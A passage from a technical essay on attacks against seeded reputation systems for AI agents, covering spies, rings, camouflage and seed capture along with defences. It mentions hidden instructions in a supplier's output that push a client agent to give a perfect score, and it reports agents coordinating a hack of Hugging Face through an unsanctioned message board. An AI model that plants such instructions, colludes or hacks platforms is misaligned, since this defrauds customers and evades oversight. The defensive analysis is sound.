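| 3 | 0.370 | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.175 |

An attacker's best target is agent 3, which isn't a seed but is trusted by all three of the other honest agents. Nobody has checked agent 3, so it may be easier to fool than the seed.

In a large network, seeds are valuable targets because the restart guarantees each one a minimum score. With 100 equal seeds and a = 0.2, that minimum is 0.002. An attacker who wins 5% of one seed's trust gets at least 4 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0004, about 20 times the average score on Base.

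The work needed to earn that 5% depends on how much the seed has hired. Local trust is a share of the client's total, so one good job earns 20% of a client's trust if its total was 4, but only 1% if its total was 99. Agents that score highly but have hired few others are therefore good targets for an attacker, and a newly appointed seed with a short hiring record is an especially good one. This is another reason to prefer seeds that have rated many agents.

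Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012), in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, describe a targeted attack that exploits the higher ranking EigenTrust gives to peers near the seeds. They propose letting each user choose their own seeds from a social network. In their simulations, this did better than EigenTrust under several patterns of trade and attack.

### Honey pots and planted links

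On the web, spammers build honey pots, useful pages with hidden links to spam, to win attack edges. Among agents, an attacker could offer a cheap and reliable invoice reader and use its good reputation to recommend agents that steal.

A spammer can gain links without offering anything useful by posting them on someone else's message board. A client agent that reads a supplier's output before rating it may be open to a similar trick, because the output can contain hidden instructions to give a perfect score. The client would then create the attack edge even if the work was bad.

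Gyöngyi and colleagues' seven-page example web shows how much trust attackers can gain from one such link. Page 4, a seed, links only to page 5, which is bad. The three bad pages together score only 0.23 because they also pass trust to a good page or lose it. If they linked only to one another, they would hold 0.71 of all trust. At TrustRank's usual a = 0.15, the multiplier is 5.67.

Spam pages often link to good pages, partly to make their honey pots more convincing. These links give away some of the trust the spam pages receive, so an attacker has to choose between looking normal and keeping all of that trust.

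### EigenTrust's simulated attacks

Kamvar and colleagues tested these strategies in a simulated file-sharing network. The base version had 60 good peers, three seeds and 42 malicious peers. The malicious peers had the advantage of connecting to the ten best-connected peers when they joined and answering the most popular 20% of queries. Good peers served a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The researchers varied the number of peers for each attack. The counts of good peers below include the three seeds.

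| Attack | What the malicious peers do | Peers | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: individuals | Always serve bad files and rate other bad servers highly when they meet them | 63 good, up to 70% malicious | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| B: ring | Always serve bad files, and each gives all its trust to the next in a loop | 63 good, up to 70% malicious | About 10% of downloads are bad |
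| C: camouflage | Form the same ring but sometimes serve good files | 53 good, 20 malicious | At most 28% of downloads are bad |
| D: spies | Some always serve good files and give all their trust to a ring that serves bad ones | 63 good, 40 malicious | 5,000 bad downloads for 400 good files served |

The ring did no better than the first attack, although it looks more dangerous. Good peers never had a reason to rate its members well, so g was close to zero and the ring had almost no trust to circulate. When 40% of peers were malicious, 87% of downloads were bad without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Most of the remaining bad files came from good peers' mistakes.

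The ring gained its first attack edges through camouflage, by serving some good files among the bad. This did the most damage when half the malicious peers' files were good. A higher share attracted more peers but left fewer chances to cheat them. At 30% good files, the malicious peers served 1,850 good files and 5,000 bad ones. That may not be worthwhile for an attacker trying to keep good files off the network, but an agent attacker could be paid for its good jobs.

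Malicious peers that behave well often enough can even outrank honest ones. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *EigenTrust++*, repeated the simulation with 27% malicious peers. When the malicious peers served good files 90% of the time, those tracked in the study scored higher than the good peers, which served good files 95% of the time. The malicious peers kept their trust within their group, while the good peers shared theirs more widely.

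Kamvar and colleagues also discuss two attacks without reporting simulations of them. In one, an attacker creates thousands of identities and has each cheat once before replacing it. Their system reserves 10% of requests for peers that score zero, and nearly all of those requests would go to the attacker's identities, shutting out honest newcomers. In the other, which they say EigenTrust doesn't address, a peer serves a virus once in every 100 requests.

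The virus attack is a greater concern for agents than it was for music files. An agent could process 99 invoices correctly and divert the payment on the hundredth. Its customer would record 99 satisfactory jobs and one unsatisfactory, a difference of 98, even if the theft cost more than all the other jobs were worth.

### Why spies are harder to stop

Kamvar and colleagues report that spies caused 12.5 bad downloads for every good file they served. Attackers using camouflage had to serve more than 1,000 good files to cause 5,000 bad downloads, which is fewer than five per good file. The researchers conclude that using spies would probably be the best strategy for attacking a trust-based network. Even so, EigenTrust did better than no reputation system in every mix of spies and bad servers they tried.

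The strategy works because an agent can serve its customers well and still rate other agents dishonestly. A camouflaged peer is eventually exposed because the customers it cheats stop trusting it. A spy never cheats a customer, so its record stays perfect however many bad agents it recommends.

Agents 5 and 6 could divide the work this way, with agent 5 reading invoices well and agent 6 stealing from its clients. EigenTrust turns those clients' complaints into zeros, so agent 6 keeps its score of 0.139, all of which comes through agent 5. The attacker could also have agent 5 do good work in one field and recommend an accomplice in another, where agent 5's clients have no experience of their own.

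Dishonest ratings from peers that serve well can undermine EigenTrust even without an organised group of spies. In another of Fan and colleagues' simulations, good peers served properly but sometimes rated others dishonestly. When 40% of their ratings were dishonest and 10% to 30% of peers were malicious, customers received more bad files with EigenTrust than when they chose at random.

In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) measured how badly EigenTrust does against spies. They used the same kind of simulation, with 100 good peers, five seeds and a 2% chance that a good peer would serve a bad file. The table shows the share of bad downloads with EigenTrust alone and then with two added measures, badness and dishonesty.

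| Attack | 10% malicious | 25% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 6% → 3% | 7% → 3% | 8.5% → 2% |
| Ring | 6% → 3% | 7% → 3% | 10% → 2% |
| Camouflage | 4% → 3% | 11% → 3% | 22% → 2% |
| Spies | 23% → 3% | 39% → 3% | 56% → 2% |
| Spies, with bad servers that also rate good peers | 6% → 3% | 15% → 3% | 36% → 2% |

Spies were by far the most effective attackers against EigenTrust alone. With the added measures, almost all the remaining bad files came from good peers' mistakes. In the last row, the bad servers gave some of their trust to good peers to look less suspicious. EigenTrust alone did better there because less trust stayed inside the group.

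### Checking where an agent's ratings lead

One of Donato and colleagues' simpler defences reverses the direction of every favourable rating and runs EigenTrust again from the seeds. An agent gets a positive reverse score only if its own ratings lead, directly or through other agents, to a seed. Spies and their accomplices rate only one another, so their reverse scores are zero. The system then sets their trust scores to zero.

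In the six-agent network, this removes agents 5 and 6. It also removes agents 3 and 4, which are honest but have never rated agent 1 or any agent whose ratings lead to it. An honest specialist that never hires other agents would be removed for the same reason.

The attacker can pass the test while losing little trust. If agent 5 gave 1% of its trust to agent 1, both members of the ring would have a path to the seed, and the ring would lose less than 0.01 of its 0.314. Donato and colleagues respond by requiring a reverse score above a minimum, but they acknowledge that good peers with low reverse scores then lose all their trust.

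Truncated PageRank ignores an agent's closest supporters. Combining it with EigenTrust worked better than EigenTrust alone when there were few malicious peers, but the combination became unreliable as their number grew.

### Making raters answer for the agents they endorse

Badness and dishonesty use the complaints that EigenTrust discards. Each customer divides its complaints into shares that sum to 1, just as it divides its trust. An agent's badness is the sum of the complaint shares against it, each multiplied by the complaining customer's trust score. A rater's dishonesty is the sum of the badness of the agents it has rated. As printed, the formula includes agents the rater complained about, which would penalise raters for complaining, so the sum is presumably meant to cover only the agents they praised.

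Suppose agent 3 hires agent 6, is cheated, and has no other complaints. Agent 6's badness then equals agent 3's trust score, 0.196. Agent 5, the spy, praised agent 6, so its dishonesty is also 0.196, even though it has never done a bad job. Agent 4, the client that the spy fooled, praised agent 5 but not agent 6, so its dishonesty is zero.

It would not do so if agent 4 had praised agent 6 after one good job. Agent 4's dishonesty would then be at least as high as the spy's, because the formula treats lies and mistakes the same way. Agents that hire widely would also be at risk, because the formula adds up badness instead of averaging it. An agent with 200 decent suppliers, each with a badness of 0.001, would have a dishonesty of 0.2 and look worse than agent 5.

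Donato and colleagues recognise that the method can penalise good peers. When few peers are malicious, using the average badness or dishonesty as the cutoff penalises many good ones. They kept the share of false positives below 3% by adjusting the cutoffs. An operator of a real network wouldn't know which agents were malicious, so they would have much less information for choosing the cutoffs.

The more serious problem is that attackers can use false complaints to discredit honest agents. If agents 5 and 6 complain only about agent 4, agent 4's badness is 0.314, higher than agent 6's. Agent 3 gives all its trust to agent 4, so agent 3's dishonesty is also 0.314. The two false complaints would therefore make agents 3 and 4, which are honest, look worse than the thief. Donato and colleagues leave for future work the case of groups that try to discredit honest peers, so their very good results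 don't cover this attack.

The measures also work less well against attackers that don't lie. When spies worked with bad servers that rated others honestly, and half of all peers were malicious, the share of bad downloads fell from 30% to 8%, rather than to 2%.

Any penalty for a bad endorsement makes agents more reluctant to rate newcomers. EigenTrust already has a mild version of this problem, even without a penalty. If agent 4 withdrew its rating of agent 5 and gave all its trust to agent 3, its own score would rise from 0.157 to 0.296, because agent 3 sends trust back. The gain would be the same if agent 5 were an honest newcomer.

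An operator could reward honest ratings instead. Jurca and Faltings's *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* studies paying buyers for feedback based on how their reports correlate, so that telling the truth pays better than lying. This would avoid punishing a client for one unlucky endorsement, but somebody has to fund the payments, and if an agent has only one client, there are no other reports to compare with that client's.

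### Weighting raters by their agreement with others

EigenTrust++ gives more weight to raters whose past ratings resemble one's own. For two raters, it takes every agent that both have rated and compares their average ratings, where each good job counts as +1 and each bad one as −1:

similarity = 1 − √(average squared difference between their ratings)

Two raters who always agree have a similarity of 1. Suppose a customer and a spy have rated the same ten agents and agree on nine, but the spy gave +1 to an accomplice that the customer rated −1. The squared difference is 4, the average over the ten agents is 0.4, and the similarity is 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. The customer would therefore give the spy's other ratings much less weight.

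A spy can regain similarity by agreeing with the customer more often. With 99 honest ratings and the same lie, its similarity would be 0.8. The comparison also omits accomplices that the customer has never hired, so the spy can praise any number of new identities without losing similarity, and the customer can detect the lie only after an accomplice has cheated it.

Fan and colleagues report that this weighting did about as well as EigenTrust against individual attackers and rings, and clearly better against camouflage and spies. They show the comparison only in charts. They measured bad downloads, not how many honest peers lost business.

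Those losses could be large. An honest agent that tests its suppliers more carefully than others do will disagree with other raters when its opinion is most useful. In a young network, most pairs of raters have not rated any of the same agents, so the formula is undefined for them. Only 179 of the 34,338 agents in OB-David's study of Ethereum had more than one client, so there would be very little to compare.

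EigenTrust++ also bases a customer's local trust in an agent on the share of jobs that went well, rather than on the number of good jobs minus bad ones. EigenTrust treats 10,000 good jobs and 9,980 bad ones the same as 20 good jobs and no bad ones, because the difference is 20 in both cases. EigenTrust++ gives the first record about 0.5 and the second 1.

This fixes one problem but makes attack edges easier to gain. Suppose a stranger now did one job well for the purchasing agent in the earlier example, which had hired a bookkeeper, a translator, a scheduler and a researcher. EigenTrust would give the stranger 9% of the purchasing agent's trust. The new rule would give the stranger 30%, more than the bookkeeper's 27%, and would give the researcher 4% despite its six failures. A better rule would reward a high success rate only after enough jobs to make the rate meaningful.

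### Scoring ratings separately from service

A more direct response to spies is to keep two scores, one for an agent's work and one for its judgement. The work score would help customers decide whether to hire the agent. The judgement score would determine how much of its trust the agent passes on through its ratings, with the rest going back to the seeds.

If people found that agent 5's ratings were worthless, they could set its judgement score to zero. Agent 5 would then have a trust score of 0.084 for its own good work, agent 6's score would drop from 0.139 to zero, and agent 4's would rise from 0.157 to 0.209. Customers could keep using agent 5 to read invoices while ignoring its recommendations.

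The system has to choose a judgement score for agents whose ratings nobody has tested. These are the results if the seed's ratings always count fully:

| Weight given to other agents' ratings | Agent 4's score | Ring's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.157 | 0.314 |
| Half | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Half weight almost eliminates the ring but cuts agent 4's score by two fifths. With no weight, trust reaches only the agents that the seed has rated, so agent 4 disappears from the ranking along with the attackers.

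Honest agents could regain full weight by building a record of good recommendations. The system could check each recommendation by tracking how the recommended agent performs for other customers. This takes time, and it depends on customers following the recommendations and reporting the results. Deliberate tests would be faster, but an operator needs dozens of trials to detect a rater that approves only a few bad jobs. An agent that rarely hires others can't build a record as a judge, but its low judgement score would do little harm because it has few ratings to pass trust through.

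### Limiting what one rating passes on

Agent 4 gave half its trust to agent 5 because of one small job. A cap would prevent this without requiring anyone to identify the spy. If no rating can pass on more than a quarter of an agent's trust, and the unused part returns to the seed, the ring's share falls from 0.314 to 0.008.

The cap severely restricts honest agents with few suppliers. Agent 3 can now give agent 4 only a quarter of its trust, although it has hired nobody else and is satisfied with agent 4's work. Agent 4's score drops from 0.157 to 0.033, while the seed's rises from 0.238 to 0.661.

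The attacker can avoid much of the cap's effect by registering three more identities. Each of its five identities then gives a quarter of its trust to each of the other four, and no trust leaves the ring. The attacker's total rises from 0.008 to 0.032, almost as much as agent 4 has. Extra Sybil identities help here because the cap would otherwise force trust out of the ring.

EigenTrust++ uses a threshold instead of a cap. It combines the similarity between two raters with their local trust, giving similarity 85% of the weight, and passes trust only to agents whose combined support reaches the threshold. The threshold can be fixed at one half or drawn at random for each agent. This rule blocks trust from reaching some spies, but also from reaching honest newcomers with a few good ratings from unfamiliar clients.

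A customer may not need a score for every agent. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi et al. propose producing a white list of the size a user needs, with provable guarantees against Sybil identities, instead of classifying the whole network. A firm that needs 20 reliable suppliers could stop after finding them, without judging distant agents. Honest agents left off the list would lose the work, even if nobody had found anything wrong with them.

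## Attackers who take over a seed

An honest seed that has endorsed an attacker can withdraw the rating once it learns of the mistake, but a seed the attacker controls will keep it. MeatballWiki, an online-community wiki to which Levien contributed, divides the members of a trust network into good, bad and confused. Confused members behave well but trust some bad members by mistake. A proof that a trust metric resists attack can allow for confused seeds, but it has to assume that no seed is bad.

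### What a captured seed is worth

Suppose agents 1 and 4 are equal seeds in the six-agent network and a = 0.2. An attacker takes over agent 4 and has it give all its trust to agent 5.

| Agent | Agent 4 honest | Agent 4 captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (seed) | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.067 |
| 4 (seed) | 0.225 | 0.153 |
| 5 (attacker) | 0.251 | 0.341 |
| 6 (attacker) | 0.200 | 0.273 |
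| Attacker's total | 0.451 | 0.767 |

Agents 4, 5 and 6 now form a closed group, so their total trust is their advance trust plus (1 − a)/a times the trust that outsiders give them. Agent 4 has 0.5 of the advance trust. Agent 3 is the only outsider that rates the group, and it gives all its trust to agent 4, so the total is 0.5 + 4 × 0.067 = 0.767.

The 0.5 doesn't depend on anyone's rating of agent 4, because the restart gives agent 4 another 0.1 in every round. If agent 3 discovers the takeover and withdraws its rating, its row is empty because it has rated nobody else. EigenTrust then fills the row with the seed vector, which sends half of agent 3's trust back to agent 4, and the group still holds 0.682. If agent 3 gave its trust to agent 1 instead, the group would hold exactly 0.5, and no honest agent could reduce that by changing its ratings.

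The trust gained by capturing an ordinary agent is much less durable. If agent 1 were the only seed, the same takeover would give the group 0.533, but agent 3 could cut that to zero by withdrawing its rating.

Raising the restart probability doesn't help much either. Increasing a from 0.2 to 0.5 nearly eliminated the ring when agent 1 was the only seed, but with agent 4 captured as a seed, it only reduces the attacker's share from 0.767 to 0.583.

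An attacker who captures one of K equal seeds gains at least 1/K of all trust. With 100 seeds, that is 1%, enough to give about 500 identities the average score on Base.

### How a seed can change hands

An attacker could gain control of a seed in several ways:

- Someone steals the keys that the agent uses to sign its ratings. *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* represents this as an attack in which the thief can add or change ratings, but only those that the victims give.
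- The operator takes a bribe, or sells the agent to someone who wants its seed status.
- The agent reads material that manipulates it into giving ratings it would not otherwise give. Its keys and its operator remain the same.
- The operator changes the model, the prompt or the tools after the check, perhaps as an innocent upgrade.

An attacker may also have controlled the seed from the start. In their paper on *SybilBelief*, a method for detecting fake accounts, Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013) consider both known good accounts that are compromised and fake accounts that get onto the list of trusted accounts. They also note that when an attacker compromises an account, its links with honest users become attack edges. A seed has usually collected many favourable ratings, so an attacker who compromises it gets all of them at once.

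### Can the seeds stay anonymous?

Kamvar and colleagues call the seeds essential to EigenTrust and say it is important that none belongs to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few and leave it to others to study how to choose them. They also claim that the seeds can stay anonymous, in which case an attacker wouldn't know which agents to target.

But the paper's own protocol reveals which peers are seeds. In the simple distributed version, each peer first asks all the peers that have downloaded from it for their entries in the seed vector. A peer that has served a single file to a seed therefore learns that the recipient is a seed. The simulated seeds would have been easy to spot anyway, because they started with ten neighbours instead of two and never went offline.

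Anonymity is even harder when the ratings and scores are public. Anyone can then work out how much of an agent's score comes from other agents, and the rest must be advance trust. Before the takeover, agent 4 scored 0.225. Agent 3 scored 0.157 and passed on 80% of it, or 0.125, to agent 4. The remaining 0.100 is a × p(4), so with a = 0.2, agent 4 must have half the advance trust. An attacker who doesn't know a can find it by looking for the value that leaves most agents with no remainder.

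Rounding the scores would do little to hide the seeds, because the restart alone gives each seed on a list of 100 a much higher score than the average agent on Base. An operator could publish only a ranking, but customers then couldn't recompute the scores to check them. Attackers can already see ERC-8004's ratings, and they have fewer agents to check if the operator picks seeds from a public register of certified agents. It is safer to assume that attackers know who the seeds are.

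### Few seeds or many

A short list of seeds is easier to check, but each seed is worth more to an attacker. Suppose all seeds have equal weight and each has an independent 2% chance of being captured in a year.

| Seeds | Chance of losing at least one | Advance trust lost with each | Chance of losing a third or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 33% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 87% | 1% | almost zero |

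In every row, the average loss is 2% of the advance trust. A longer seed list replaces rare, disastrous losses with frequent small ones. This is usually better, because customers are still mostly safe when attackers control 1% of the advance trust. Kamvar and colleagues used three seeds in their simulations. If an attacker had captured one, the attacker's group would have held at least a third of all trust.

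However, the 2% chance of capture is unlikely to stay the same as the list grows. An operator with 1,000 hours a year for checks can spend 100 hours on each of ten seeds, or ten hours on each of 100. If the shorter checks raised the chance of capture to 5%, the average loss would also rise to 5%. A list of a few dozen well-checked seeds is probably a sensible compromise for most operators.

### Seeds that fail together

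The table assumes that captures are independent, which is doubtful for AI agents. If 100 seeds run on the same model, a manipulation that works on one may work on all of them. A 2% chance that somebody finds one that works on all of them is a 2% chance of losing the entire seed list, however long it is.

Seeds that share a model might also collude without any outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents from one developer can collude.

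Seeds that share an operator create the same problem, since one bribe or one stolen password may be enough to capture them all. So do seeds that share an auditor, if a dishonest auditor could approve many of them. Whoever runs a reputation system could therefore limit the share of advance trust that depends on any one model developer, agent operator or auditor. If only five developers supply all the models, however, the limit for each developer cannot be lower than a fifth.

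### Binding an agent to its code and owner

Someone who steals an agent's key can sign any program's output as if it came from that agent. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose an identity that depends on the program as well as the key. They combine a fingerprint of the agent's code, a fingerprint of its configuration and an identifier for the responsible person or organisation, and register the result on a blockchain. Changing the code or the configuration changes its fingerprint.

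The agent then has to prove that it matches the registration. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that this program gave this output, without revealing the private data it used. The process has three stages:

1. The owner looks into a camera, and the agent proves that the face is close enough to the one stored in its configuration.
2. The agent proves that its configuration matches the fingerprint on the blockchain.
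3. At each turn of the job, it proves that the registered program processed the inputs correctly. Each proof also checks the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step unnoticed.

Lin and colleagues timed a prototype on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip.

| Step | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15 s | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31 s | 28 ms |
| First turn | 40 s | 43 ms |
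| Second turn | 38 s | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 38 s | 93 ms |

Customers can check a proof almost instantly, but the agent needs nearly three minutes to produce the proofs for a three-turn job. Zhang and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later found that this time depends heavily on the amount of data. Proving the last step took 45 to 52 seconds with 1 kilobyte of data and 180 to 190 seconds with 16 kilobytes. At that rate of growth, a megabyte would take more than two hours, and 400 scanned invoices would come to many megabytes. The researchers consider that proving all of a language model's reasoning takes too much computation for routine work. Their design proves the configuration at startup, audits logs in batches, and saves the most detailed proofs for disputes.

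This would make it harder to use a stolen key or secretly change a seed's prompt. It may not reveal a change of model, though, because when the model runs on another company's server, the proof can show that an answer came from that server but not which model produced it.

The method also can't show that the agent behaves well. A bribed owner would pass the face check, and a dishonest program can still produce a valid proof that it followed its code exactly. Lin and colleagues say that checking the owner's face prevents command injection, which means hijacking the agent with unauthorised instructions. The check could stop a stranger from operating the agent directly, but it wouldn't block instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads for its real owner. The proof would then accurately record how the registered program processed the malicious document.

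Company agents raise a further difficulty. The sample identity in the paper belongs to the sales division of a laptop retailer. The retailer would have to use an employee's face for this identity and update the record when that employee left.

### Expiry and fresh checks

A seed's status should expire unless somebody renews it. If it lasts until somebody revokes it, captured seeds on a neglected list will keep receiving trust. Lin and colleagues' permission credentials already have an expiry date and a check for revocation. Their registry also records every update to an agent, and an update to a seed could trigger an early review.

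How long a captured seed survives depends on how often people check it and how likely a check is to find the problem. Suppose checks are T months apart, and each has a probability d of detecting a capture. An attacker who takes over at a random time keeps the seed for an average of:

T ÷ 2 + T × (1 − d) ÷ d

A yearly check that detects 90% of captures leaves the attacker in control for 7.3 months on average. A quarterly check that detects only half of them cuts this to 4.5 months. Frequent, modest checks can therefore be better than rare, thorough ones, but only if the attacker can't predict the dates and behave well on those days, so random dates are better.

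The expiry dates should also differ between seeds. If a developer replaced a model that most of the seeds used, reviewing all those seeds at once could leave the list nearly empty. Some software gives every agent equal advance trust when it has no seeds.

### Removing a captured seed

Taking agent 4 off the seed list is only a partial remedy. These are the results if agent 1 becomes the only seed and agent 3 still trusts agent 4:

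| Response | Agent 4 | Ring | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.613 | 0.767 |
| Remove agent 4 from the seed list | 0.107 | 0.427 | 0.533 |
| Also ignore agent 4's ratings | 0.186 | 0 | 0.186 |
| Remove agent 4 from the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first response, the attacker still holds more than half of all trust, because agent 3's rating continues to pass trust to the group. The operator also has to decide what to do with agent 4's ratings. Ignoring all of them would hurt any honest agent that had no other client, so the operator might keep the ratings from before the takeover if it can establish when that happened.

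Attackers can also exploit the removal of seeds. If they control one of ten equal seeds and get five honest ones removed with false accusations, their share of the advance trust doubles to 20%. The operator therefore needs evidence before removing a seed permanently, although it could suspend one during an investigation. Several people should have to approve changes to the seed list, since an attacker who could edit it alone wouldn't need to take over a seed.

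### Taking the lowest score

An operator can limit the damage from a capture it hasn't discovered by calculating scores with different subsets of the seeds and keeping each agent's lowest score. This uses the same arithmetic as leaving out one seed at a time. Suppose there are ten equal seeds and three agents each score 0.01:

| Where the agent's trust comes from | Lowest score with any one seed left out |
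|---|---|
| One seed | 0 |
| Two seeds equally | 0.0056 |
| Ten seeds equally | 0.01 |

An attacker whose trust comes entirely from one captured seed scores zero when that seed is left out. To tolerate two captured seeds, the operator would leave out two at a time. It doesn't need to try every pair, because an agent's lowest score comes from leaving out the two seeds that contribute most to its score. The drawback is that honest specialists and newcomers whose trust comes from a single seed also score zero.

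The subsets have to overlap. If the operator scored agents once with seed 1 alone and once with the captured seed 4 alone, all the honest agents (1, 2 and 3) would have a lowest score of zero, because agent 4 now leads only to the ring. Agent 5 would keep 0.237.

Even well-chosen subsets of seeds don't help when honest agents still endorse the captured seed. When agents 1, 2 and 4 are the seeds and each is left out in turn, agent 5's lowest score is again 0.237, while no honest agent's lowest score is above 0.067. The ring gets its trust through agent 3, which the honest seeds can reach.

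Gong and colleagues use a similar precaution when they have a list of genuine users but no known fakes. They repeatedly pick random users to treat as fakes, estimate the probability that each user is genuine, and keep each user's lowest estimate. They vary the supposed fakes rather than the trusted users, so their results don't directly support the rule for seeds.

### Experiments with bad seeds

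Few researchers have tested what happens when seeds are bad. Kamvar and colleagues drew all their simulated seeds from the good peers, and Zhang and colleagues gave their EigenTrust baselines seeds that stayed honest throughout. In the most relevant experiments, which used social networks, researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the accounts that a method starts from.

*Structure-based Sybil Detection in Social Networks via Local Rule-based Propagation* (2018) used Facebook data to test detection methods when some of the labels were wrong. SybilRank did worse than random guessing when more than 20% were wrong. SybilBelief and one version of SybilSCAR, the paper's own method, tolerated up to 40%. *Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) mislabelled up to half the accounts and again found that SybilBelief was robust and SybilRank was not.

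SybilBelief can weigh evidence both for and against a user. In its basic rule, the probability that a user is genuine is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the sum of the evidence from the user's friends. If one friend is a captured seed that counts as +1 and three are known fakes that count as −1 each, x is −2 and the probability is 12%. EigenTrust would pass on the captured seed's trust in full, whatever the other three were. But SybilBelief has this advantage only if somebody has already identified the fakes.

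Wrong labels only approximate a takeover, because researchers usually choose them at random, whereas an attacker would pick the most valuable seeds and change their ratings. *Absolute Trust* (2016) comes closer by simulating peers that behave well until they have earned a reputation and then turn malicious. It found that some could win election as "power nodes", the highly trusted peers in one type of reputation system, and then misuse the position. Those peers, however, earned their status through good scores rather than human vetting. No published test seems to cover AI agents that pass a human check, become seeds, and then fall under an attacker's control.
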